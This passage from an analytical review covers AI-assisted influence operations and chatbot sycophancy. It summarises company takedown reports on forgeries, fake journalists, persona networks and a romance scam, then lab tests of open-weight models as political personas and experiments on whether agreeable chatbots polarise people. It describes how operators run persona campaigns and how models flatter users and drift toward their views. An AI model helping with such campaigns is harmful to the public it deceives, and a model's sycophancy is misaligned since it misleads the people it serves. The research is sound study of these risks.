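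Dark Clark takes its name from Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Their good-faith research made up much of what the centre published. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the operators' internal documents covered wage scales, hiring and firing.

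The operation's forgeries spread furthest. Its operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. Johnson describes one clip in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water. The government had to deny it. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that the operators impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

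The rating of 5 needs careful reading because a government's denial shows that it thought a rumour had spread far enough to need an answer, but not how many people believed it or whether anyone changed their politics. The water clip is still a good example of AI-assisted material reaching a divided public at a tense moment, but it gave everyone the same message and did not interact with viewers.

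The operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists and offered their articles about the US-Iran conflict to small and midsize publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the pitches. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles ran in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. As with Fish Food, the same people got very different results with the same tool, depending on whether someone with an audience published the text.

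Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that Michael Harrison, one of the seven invented journalists, had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Articles under the operation's bylines were still appearing in October, so Meta's action in the spring had not ended the publishing.

Two smaller operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report followed the same pattern, and both received a low 4 because news websites had published their articles, although few people engaged with them on Facebook. In the operation OpenAI called "No Bell", the Russian user who wrote about Africa published many of the articles under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The other operation, "Trolling Stone", defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its operators used ChatGPT to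 write articles and much of the apparent discussion in the comments beneath them.

OpenAI said Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier. That seems right. The rise from 2 to 5 in two and a half years reflects who the operators were more than what ChatGPT added. The evidence on Dark Clark points towards Politology, an organisation that reportedly succeeded Prigozhin's influence operations and would have had years of practice.

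### Personas for hire

Commercial operators are in some ways better suited to polarization than states because they don't need a political cause of their own. In 2025, for example, Anthropic exposed a business that ran social media personas for clients. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each one should comment on, like or share real users' posts. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operators prioritized lasting engagement over sudden popularity. Their system had much of what a campaign using sycophantic agents would need, although its personas promoted mostly moderate views.

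Such operators also move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic exposed that year to an actor OpenAI had previously disrupted under the name "A2Z".

A French advertising agency, LKM Company, came closer to polarizing people. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to it, along with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and more than 250 accounts that commented on them. The agency regularly rewrote the same news story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. It also added political angles to stories that had none. Anthropic believes the network changed its politics to suit whoever was paying, so any polarization may have been a by-product of serving different customers. Most of the articles attracted little visible engagement, and Anthropic rated the operation 2.

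Another firm, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri of Istanbul, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform combined about a thousand fake X accounts with voter records and census data, and targeted the country's disputes over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic also rated this operation 2. In a third case, an account that Anthropic connected to the surveillance vendor S2T generated posts for invented supporters and opponents of the Iranian government. Anthropic read this as an effort to manipulate both sides of the conflict, but it caught the project at the pilot stage and does not think the accounts were used.

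These three cases show that companies will build tools for exploiting divisions and sell them to more than one side. They provide no evidence that the tools made anyone more hostile.

### Conversation at scale: a romance scam

The best-documented case of warm, partly automated conversation with large numbers of people is a romance scam, not a political campaign. The scam, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. Social media ads for a fake dating service led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then directed him to Telegram, where automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both handled the conversation. The receptionist became more romantic and more sexual, and once the man trusted her, she passed him to a "mentor", who pressed him to complete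 a series of increasingly expensive tasks.

The scammers' own messages suggest they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure, but it thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. That is far more measurable harm than the reports document for most political operations.

Some of this would carry over to politics. A small staff using a language model can keep many friendly conversations going at once, even in a language its managers don't speak. Advertising can supply the audience that Fish Food's smaller accounts lacked, and OpenAI thinks targeted ads were a key reason people engaged with the scam. A political operator could in principle buy attention the same way and have a sycophantic agent handle the conversations that follow.

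Other parts of the scam would be harder to use in a polarization campaign. The men had answered an advertisement for a dating service, so they wanted someone to flatter them and expected strangers to be forward. Few people go looking for a stranger to agree with them about immigration, although some might enjoy it once it started. The scammers could also measure their success reliably. Their daily reports listed a "kill" value for each man, the amount they hoped to extract at the end, and they knew the approach had worked as soon as he paid. A political operator cannot easily see whether somebody has come to despise the other party. The scam's income also paid for its human workers. A scam can make a profit if a small fraction of its targets pay, whereas a campaign to polarize a country has to affect a great many people and earns nothing from them.

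The scammers also used the chatbot only for first contact and left the hardest part, pressuring the target, to a human mentor using ChatGPT. Date Bait is therefore weak evidence that an agent working alone could change anyone's mind.

In a smaller but much more political case from Anthropic's report, people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, had an AI agent clone a real activist's Telegram account. The agent read about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise the account was AI-assisted. The network also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

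This shows that a model can hold political conversations with real people under a false identity, which none of the open-weight cases established. But the agent relied on trust the activist had already earned, so it did not have to win that trust by being agreeable. Nothing in Anthropic's account indicates that it flattered the contacts or made their views more extreme. Its operators wanted to strengthen the MEK against both the Iranian government and the monarchists. The known contacts number in the dozens, while the scammers claimed hundreds.

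### From low impact to low threat

The case for reassurance is that AI companies have exposed many operations, several of them run by states or professional firms, and most reached almost nobody. On this view, if such campaigns worked, some of the reports would show it.

Part of this argument holds up well. The comparisons within Fish Food and Bogus Bylines don't depend on which operations the companies caught, because the same operators succeeded with one channel and failed with another. Operators also sometimes admit failure. A Chinese police unit told its superiors that very few of its posts had drawn much response, even though it had good reason to claim the opposite.

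The wider conclusion, about operations in general, is much less secure because takedown reports cover only operations that somebody caught. The share of caught operations that have little impact matches the share among all operations only if impact is unrelated to the chance of being caught. Suppose that out of 100 operations, 80 are noisy and ineffective and 20 are quiet and effective. If companies catch half of the noisy ones and one in twenty of the quiet ones, they will report 40 failures and one success. Readers will think that 98 percent of operations fail, when the true figure is 80 percent.

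The numbers are invented, and the bias could also run the other way. A forged recording that a government has to deny attracts investigators, who may miss an unremarkable failure. Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. Because the size and direction of the bias are unknown, nobody can correct for it, and the share of failures in these reports is a poor guide to the actual share.

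Takedowns also cut operations short. Anthropic says it disrupted LKM's network before it could build a real audience. If so, the low rating partly reflects the ban. But the agency had set up its websites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least several months and thousands of articles with which to find readers.

What happened in private is even harder to judge, because the evidence often comes from the operators themselves. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but the platform existed partly to manufacture such figures, and one request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Date Bait's income and the Chinese police unit's claims to have silenced dissidents are hard to trust for the same reason. Discarding all such claims would make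 the operations look weaker, but it would also remove nearly everything known about what they did in private messages.

The ratings themselves reward a particular kind of success, as a comparison of these cases makes plain:

| Operation | Breakout rating | Main evidence of spread |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | 5 | Forgeries that drew fact-checks and official denials |
| Bogus Bylines | 4 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
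| No Bell | Low 4 | Articles on African news websites |
| Trolling Stone | Low 4 | Articles on Argentine news websites |
| Fish Food | High 3 | Posts by large accounts on X and Telegram |
| Burke Institute | Low 3 | Several platforms, some signs of a real audience |
| LKM Company | 2 | Its own websites and X accounts |
| Cloned Iranian activist | 2 | The network's own media and accounts |
| Tech and tariffs | 1 | Posts on X only |

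Trolling Stone ranks higher than Fish Food because regional news sites ran its articles, even though one Fish Food tweet had over 150,000 views. The cloned activist scores 2 because of the network's public posts, and the private conversations barely affect that score.

The largest gap concerns open-weight models. A Malian intelligence contractor used Claude to help design a surveillance system, then ran the finished system on local models. Anthropic banned the contractor but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the system. An influence operation could also use a company's model for design and then run on local models. OpenAI said it could not determine why the operators who attacked American data centres had used an American model, when other Chinese teams preferred Chinese models running on their own machines. One possible explanation is that OpenAI sees only the operators who have not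 switched to local models.

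## Laboratory tests of open-weight models as political personas

Outsiders cannot observe an open-weight model that someone runs privately, but anyone can download the same model and test it. Several research groups have done this to see whether such models can play a political character and whether they keep flattering people while doing so. Nearly all of these tests share the weakness that language models wrote the messages and also read and scored them.

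### Eight personas on Reddit

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran four small models on ordinary hardware to see how well they could argue politics in character. Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.2 were open-weight models with 24 to 30 billion parameters. The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into Chrome.

Olejnik wrote eight personas, ranging from far left to far right, with different styles and tones. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, for example, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational. Each also had a general stance to take, such as agreeing, disagreeing or staying neutral. Four models replied as each persona to 180 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In each thread, they replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the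 poster's mind. The second reply therefore had to address a counter-argument. This produced 11,520 replies in total.

Qwen3 then scored every reply, including its own. The main measure, persona fidelity, is a simple average:

persona fidelity = (style + tone + political stance) / 3

Each part is scored from 1 to 5, and the median was between 4.1 and 4.3. Qwen3 detected no refusals in the 11,520 replies, from which Olejnik calculates that the true refusal rate for requests like these is below about 0.03 percent. The models were standard releases with their safeguards on, so the result supports the idea that much of a polarization campaign would not need an uncensored model. However, short forum replies are a mild request, and the models might refuse more often if asked for a threat or a forged document.

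Olejnik found that the persona mattered more than the model. Differences between models explained at most about 5 percent of the variation in fidelity and in how closely replies followed the persona's ideology. If models generally differ this little, restricting any one of them would achieve little, because an operator could switch to another. But the four models were of the same generation, and the three with known sizes were similar in size, so the test cannot show how a much weaker or stronger model would do. Persona design made a visible difference. When Qwen3 saw the whole exchange and not just the reply, its fidelity score for the empathetic moderate answering a counter-argument rose by almost half a point, and its score for a sarcastic right-winger fell by about as much. The models did differ a lot in keeping to the requested length of about 300 characters, the only instruction that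 can be checked without a judge. When answering original posts, Qwen3 came within a fifth of that length 3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for Gemini Nano.

The other main finding is that the far-left and far-right personas gave extreme replies more often when they answered counter-arguments than when they replied to original posts. Olejnik counted a reply as extreme if Qwen3 rated its rhetoric as strong and found explicit signs of the ideology, such as nationalist or anti-capitalist themes. Depending on the model, 42 to 64 percent of replies to original posts were extreme, compared with 69 to 85 percent of replies to counter-arguments.

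That is a reason to worry about AI accounts that start arguments, but a sycophantic agent mostly agrees with people. The persona closest to a friendly extremist, a far-right one with an empathetic and analytical manner, gave extreme answers to 37 to 67 percent of counter-arguments. The aggressive, sarcastic far-right persona did so for 94 to 97 percent. Warmth may not fully explain the difference, because the two personas also had different stances.

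No human rated any of the replies, and Olejnik did not measure persuasion. Qwen3 does not seem to have favoured its own replies, which got the lowest fidelity scores of the four. A bigger concern is that replies a language model rates as convincingly conservative might strike an actual conservative as caricature. Human checks are feasible. For *When Agents Persuade* (2026), three experts labelled 200 articles by the open model Llama 3.1 for propaganda without seeing an automated detector's results.

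Each test also involved only a single reply. Olejnik describes lasting personas and suggests that their sameness could expose them, but staying consistent across 180 unrelated threads is a different skill from staying in character with one person for weeks.

### Flattery from inside a persona

Olejnik tested obedience to the operator, while *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model playing a persona still shifts its answers towards the user's politics. The researchers gave 13 models, most of them open-weight, short news items on 450 political disputes and asked for comment. Some prompts also included the user's opinion, a description of the user's political type, or both. A panel of three models, two of them also among the 13 tested, scored the answers from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and people checked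 a small sample.

Five of the models, including the Mistral model that Olejnik used, repeated the test while playing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character. The character changed the model's starting position but had much less effect on how far the model then shifted towards the user's views. A model playing a conservative would therefore tend to sound more conservative when talking to a conservative and more moderate when talking to a liberal. An operator who wants to flatter one camp gets this behaviour without extra effort, but has to counteract it if the same account is also meant to provoke the other camp.

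Fu and colleagues also found differences between models that suggest the choice of model may matter. Some models responded more to what the user said, and others to what kind of person the user was. The second tendency is risky for an agent meant to affirm people, because the agent would be inferring a person's views from a stereotype.

### Agents that radicalize each other

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied longer conversations, in which two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, talked to each other for 30 turns. One copy, the target, played one of 3,309 personas, each based on a respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey. In the condition the researchers call resonance, the other copy, the influencer, first identified a belief the target cared about and then tried to strengthen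 it. In the persuasion condition, the influencer promoted a belief that meant little to the target. In the control conversations, it discussed the same beliefs neutrally.

Every five turns, the target answered questions outside the conversation. It rated the belief's importance and reported how much money and time it would give, and whether it would join a protest that might turn violent or go to war for the belief. It also rated its feelings towards supporters and opponents from 0 to 100, and the gap between the two ratings was the measure of affective polarization.

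Both approaches pushed all six measures above the control level. The researchers compared them with this difference:

(resonance − its control) − (persuasion − its control)

Reinforcing a belief the target already valued worked better on every measure than promoting one it didn't. Seckin and colleagues plot the effect sizes as curves but give no numbers in the text, so the effects are hard to compare with those in experiments on people.

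They also compared seven tactics for reinforcing a belief (flattery, agreement, emotional support, stirring up emotion, giving the target a sense of agency, criticising opponents, and making claims without regard to evidence), plus an eighth condition that left the influencer free to choose. All of them had more effect than the control, but none was consistently the best, so flattery had no general advantage. Criticising opponents produced the greatest commitment of time and willingness to use violence. It appeared to cause less affective polarization than the other tactics because one of the models sometimes confused the belief's supporters with its opponents.

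"Radicalization" is a strong word for what happened, because the published examples of important beliefs are mostly about everyday life, such as the benefits of retirement or time outdoors. The unimportant beliefs included a preference for mountains over beaches. Resonance may have worked better partly because people take health and family more seriously than scenery, and the models were imitating people.

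A more serious problem is that the targets may have looked radicalized only because they echoed the influencer. The influencer's instructions gave it extreme positions on several of the questions that the target later answered, and neutral ones in the control conversations. Yang and colleagues found that small open models do agree readily. Seckin and colleagues tried to rule out echoing by asking about a related belief, which also became stronger, and an unimportant one, which barely moved. This shows that the target was not just giving higher numbers to everything. It does not rule out echoing, because a model that echoes enthusiasm for the outdoors would probably echo it for fresh air as well.

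People can also get bored, grow suspicious or leave, and a chatbot loses nothing by promising money. By the end of the resonance conversations, the targets broke character in 6 to 8 percent of their answers to say they were AI. Seckin and colleagues state that AI agents are not models of humans and that their study is not about human vulnerability.

The experiment may be more informative about the influencer. A model small enough to run on a home computer pursued its operator's goal through a 30-turn conversation, well beyond Olejnik's single replies. However, it sometimes misread the target's belief and attacked what it should have praised.

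### Repeated pressure and memory

An agent's scaffolding is the tools, memory and planning steps around its language model. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) reports that scaffolding makes sycophancy worse. Six models, including two from DeepSeek, judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. They then faced a follow-up in which the user asked whether they were sure, the user contradicted them, or they had to list arguments for and against. The experiment is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it involved no tools, planning or lasting memory.

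When the user contradicted them, the models abandoned a correct answer in 13 to 27.5 percent of trials. Just asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 percent of answers. Jittham's headline figure is a rise of 12.8 percentage points in how often the models called a review genuine, but the results for the six models average about 11.2. That figure is also an odd measure of sycophancy, because the user argued for whichever answer the model had rejected. The reported switches between right and wrong answers should also have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but it fell by 6.3. The paper's suggestion that more capable models are worse has little support, because in two of the three pairs the reasoning model gave up correct answers less often.

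Models often give in when someone pushes back. This is a weakness in a political persona, since a stubborn opponent might get it to change its position.

The evidence on memory is better. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models with three memory systems, which save notes from past conversations and retrieve them later. The models were more sycophantic with these systems than when they reread the earlier chat, and much of the problem came from the step that turns a conversation into notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes how an agent can accept a user's claim, write it into its notes and rely on it in a later chat that has no access to the original conversation.

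Both studies tested assistants rather than propaganda accounts. But an agent that befriends people needs a memory, and these results suggest that memory would make it agree more with its target, even where the operator wanted it to stick to a position.

### Simulated campaigns

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents, all running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of them promoted a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. When the ten knew only their goal, 82 percent of their re-shares were of each other's posts. This rose to 96 percent when they also knew who their teammates were, and was a similar 94 percent when they regularly discussed and voted on strategy as a group. An operator might therefore not have to direct the accounts closely.

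The effect on ordinary users was smaller. They re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average when the ten campaign accounts knew only their goal, and 1.02 times when the accounts also knew their teammates. Ordinary users did not comment more, and the audience did not become more varied. The researchers ran each version only three times, and ten accounts with a shared goal would almost inevitably find one another on a network of 50.

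A simulation by Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, is closer to a polarization campaign. Every agent had an opinion between −1 and 1. The researchers took a few of them, moved each to the extreme of the side it already leaned towards, and made it post more. They then tracked two quantities:

polarization = average of (opinion − mean opinion)²

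extremization = average distance of opinions from 0

The second is a form of attitude extremity. As few as six manipulators raised both, and they had the largest effect when they were spread across communities on both sides and never changed their opinions. Most runs used a hosted OpenAI model, but a DeepSeek model produced similar trends.

This resembles the Internet Research Agency's method of working within each camp. But the manipulators took over existing positions in the network, often well-connected ones, so they started with an audience that fake accounts on real platforms struggle to get. They also broadcast their posts without adapting them to individual readers. Neither quantity measures hostility towards the other side.

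*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these simulations. Using the open model Gemma 4 31B, the study exposed 10,000 simulated civilians to 1,000 campaign accounts and compared the outcome with matched runs that had no campaign. A campaign against public institutions lowered average trust by 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A second campaign promoted both trust in Russia and eating insects, and moved opinion on each by 0.13. The spread of opinions grew in both campaigns, and grew more in the one against institutions. That campaign pushed everyone in the same direction, but it may have moved some civilians more than others.

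These figures depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. Each time a civilian saw a relevant post, the program multiplied the post's persuasiveness, as judged by a model, by the civilian's trust in the source, the effect of repetition and several other factors. Different assumptions would give a different shift. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. A campaign with one fake account for every ten people would also be enormous. They did show that an open model can run every stage of a simulated campaign, from planning to adjusting its tactics. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components of such swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous ones are widely deployed.

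### How far open-weight models have moved

Olejnik's three open models date from the first half of 2025, and better ones are now available at both ends of the size range. Gemma 4 31B is a newer and only slightly larger relative of the Gemma 3 model that scored highest in Olejnik's test. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compared models with human experts at classifying text from humanitarian work. Six of the seven models in the top group were hosted, and the seventh was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Gemma 4 31B was in the next group down.

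Operators with their own servers can run stronger models, such as the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *OSReward* (2026) tested models as judges of whether other AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. The leading open-weight models did almost as well as the best closed ones, but small open models did worse. An automated propaganda campaign needs a model to judge as well as one to write, and Olejnik's judge was a small model.

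None of these newer tests involved political personas, but a model that follows complicated instructions better should also stay in character better, so Olejnik's fidelity scores probably underestimate what an operator could get today. The absence of refusals is less certain to carry over, because developers can train new models to refuse more, although uncensored versions would get around that. Sycophancy seems to persist in newer models. Fu and colleagues included Gemma 4 31B and several other recent open-weight models, and concluded that a model's political stance still depends on whom it is talking to.

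## Experiments on whether agreeable chatbots make people more extreme

A language model playing a voter may just repeat the views of whoever is talking to it, so testing whether affirmation makes people more extreme or hostile requires experiments on people. Several research groups have run such experiments, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one set of experiments, agreeable chatbots made political opinions slightly more extreme. In another, a chatbot that clearly favoured its users' views still moved them back from their initial leanings.

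### Agreement about politics

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments with 3,285 people in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how much they supported gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the four groups. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their perspective, another to one instructed to question it, and a third to GPT-4o without special instructions. The control group talked to GPT-4o about owning dogs and cats.

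Iyer reports that the validating chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The challenging chatbot lowered both, with extremity falling 2.28 points compared with the control group. These shifts are small. On a 100-point scale, a supporter of gun control who started at 70 would end up just under 73 after talking to the validating chatbot. But the shifts came from one brief conversation, on a subject where many people already have firm views. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

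The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and switched the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, added Claude and Gemini and tested which part of the agreeable behaviour made people more extreme. Some of the validating and challenging chatbots supplied facts about the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. Validating chatbots left people more extreme than challenging ones when both supplied facts, but there was no significant difference when neither did. Validation did explain why people enjoyed the conversations.

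On this evidence, a sycophantic agent may have little effect on a person's opinion if it offers only sympathy. The sympathy may still keep the person talking, which gives the agent more chances to pass on one-sided information. However, the 1,183 participants were divided among so many conditions that each had only a few hundred people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of pure flattery.

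Participants also preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to talk to them. They saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who cannot tell that a source is slanted towards their views have no reason to discount its claims.

### Agreement about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found larger effects, but in disputes between individuals, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average the models did so 49 percent more often than people did, which seems to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart for general advice questions shows gaps above a human rate of 39 percent. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The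 forum had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. Seven of the 11 were open-weight models, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, so an operator could get this behaviour from free models too.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how such endorsement affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit dilemmas and read a reply that either backed them or took the forum's side. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

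People who got the sycophantic reply rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined dilemmas and by 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to make amends, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined dilemmas but only 0.49 in the real ones. The results from the real dilemmas are probably the better guide to politics, where people bring their own opinions and experiences to the conversation. In their messages to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

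These experiments had no neutral condition, so the gap between participants who got endorsement and those who got disapproval could arise because the sycophantic replies hardened people's views, because the critical ones softened them, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that readers often took them as implicit approval.

No experiment has shown that the effect carries over from personal quarrels, such as those between flatmates, to quarrels between political parties. There is some basis for comparing the two, since the sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and a polarization campaign would presumably leave out the other side's as well. But a personal quarrel has a known opponent and a relationship that both people may want to save, and most partisans have no such relationship with the other party.

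Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a friendly, human style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. Warmth made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and endorsement had much the same effect in both styles. Like the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, this suggests that what an agreeable chatbot tells people matters more than how warmly it says it.

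### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether the same danger exists in ordinary advice. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten out of 30 decisions that economists often study, such as sharing $3 with a stranger, investing in shares, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with a prompt designed to imitate consumer products like ChatGPT.

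The chatbot was sycophantic by several measures. About 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree with and flatter people in all 30 tasks. If users took this at face value, people who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the change in that gap as

change in gap = effect of the chat on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down

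In each task, people could choose to go "up" or "down", such as by sending more or less money to the stranger. The chat lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations (a unit based on how much choices normally vary) and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103. The gap between the two groups was about 1.03 without a chat, and the chat narrowed it by 0.216, or roughly a fifth.

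Part of this convergence may be an artefact. Three of the decisions offered only two options, and someone who already leans towards the higher option can only move down. When the researchers replaced those three choices with ratings of how sure people were, the estimate fell to 0.134, which was still clearly a convergence. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push choices apart instead.

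A second version of the chatbot was instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. The share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77 percent. This extra sycophancy eliminated the convergence, and with it the benefit of the advice, but choices didn't move further apart than they would have without a chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the advice worked mainly by giving people information. In tasks with a correct answer, participants who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors. Their choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. These patterns are correlations, and the researchers did not vary facts and arguments separately. Flattery predicted the outcome less well than the balance of arguments did.

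They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models. All the models raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but none was as one-sided as the extra-sycophantic chatbot. This is reassuring about commercial assistants but less so about a campaign, whose operator can write whatever instructions suit the purpose.

### Do ordinary chatbots moderate political views?

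Only a few of the 30 decisions touched on politics, and none was about an issue like abortion. Burn-Murdoch makes a more optimistic claim about ordinary chatbots and party politics in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, an analysis for the Financial Times. He used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society to test where popular chatbots steer a conversation. All of them steered it away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that summarised the analysis, adds that the chatbots still had this moderating effect when they knew the user's politics.

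However, the analysis tested only chatbots' answers, not whether reading them changed anyone's mind. *AI Pandering*, another study of chatbots' answers, reaches a gloomier conclusion. Simulated users with different politics talked to ChatGPT and Grok, and the chatbots' answers drifted towards each user's initial view.

Both findings can be true. On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), a chatbot might give an unknown user an answer at 0. If it moves to +3 for a user at +9, it has pandered to the user, but its answer is still far more moderate than the user's own view. For someone at +1, the same answer would be more extreme than what they already believed. The answers alone therefore can't show whether the chatbot makes people more moderate or more extreme overall, because that depends on where people start and how much the answers influence them.

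DeepSeek's place on the moderate side matters because it is an open-weight model that operators have used in real campaigns. If its default answers are moderating, an operator has to overcome that tendency with instructions.

### Why the results seem to clash

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparison groups are set side by side:

| Chatbot | Compared with | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
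| Rathje and colleagues: told to validate | Chat about pets | Political extremity | +2.68 points |
| Rathje and colleagues: no instructions | Chat about pets | Political extremity | No significant rise |
| Cheng and colleagues: sycophantic, live chat | Critical chatbot | Feeling in the right (1–7) | +1.04 points |
| Conlon and Schwardmann: ordinary | No chat | Gap between opposite leanings | −0.22 standard deviations |
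| Conlon and Schwardmann: extra sycophantic | No chat | Gap between opposite leanings | No significant change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann: extra sycophantic | Ordinary chatbot | Gap between opposite leanings | +0.18 standard deviations |

People who talked to the more agreeable of two chatbots ended up surer of themselves in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and further apart in the one by Conlon and Schwardmann. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, the more agreeable chatbot left people more extreme, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. The studies that compared an agreeable chatbot with no conversation on the subject produced different results. Cheng and colleagues had no such comparison group.

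Participants preferred sycophantic chatbots in the first two sets of experiments, but those in the third found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are consistent because the first two sets compared agreement with opposition, while the third compared a normal amount of agreement with more of it. People seem to like being agreed with up to a point, so an operator whose chatbot agrees too much may lose them.

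The validating chatbot in the first row raised extremity, but the extra-sycophantic one in the fifth row did not. Both were compared with a control group and both had been told to be agreeable, so neither the comparison group nor the instruction to agree is enough to explain the difference. How strongly each chatbot was told to agree might explain it. Even the extra-sycophantic chatbot gave opposing considerations almost a quarter of the time, and people may have learned enough from those to offset the flattery.

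A related explanation is that chatbots offer advice in some cases and mainly validation in others. Someone facing an unfamiliar puzzle about savings can learn a lot from even a biased chatbot, while someone who has argued about gun control for years may learn only a few more points for their own side. This fits the finding that one-sided facts drove the political effect. It fits less well with another of Conlon and Schwardmann's results, that choices converged about as much in subjective tasks as in those with a correct answer. The chatbot therefore cannot have been useful only because it supplied correct answers.

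The studies also differed in whether they measured choices or attitudes. The choices often involved money, and participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier. People have held their opinions on abortion for longer, can exaggerate them in a survey without penalty, and often see them as part of who they are. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm on topics tied to identity. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has tested the same chatbot on both kinds of question with the same people. The evidence that one-sided information plays a role is stronger, because Rathje and colleagues varied it directly.

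### How a reasonable person can become too sure

None of this requires people to be gullible or vain. Even someone who weighs evidence perfectly can become overconfident by misjudging where the evidence comes from. The standard tool for showing this is Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person should revise a belief:

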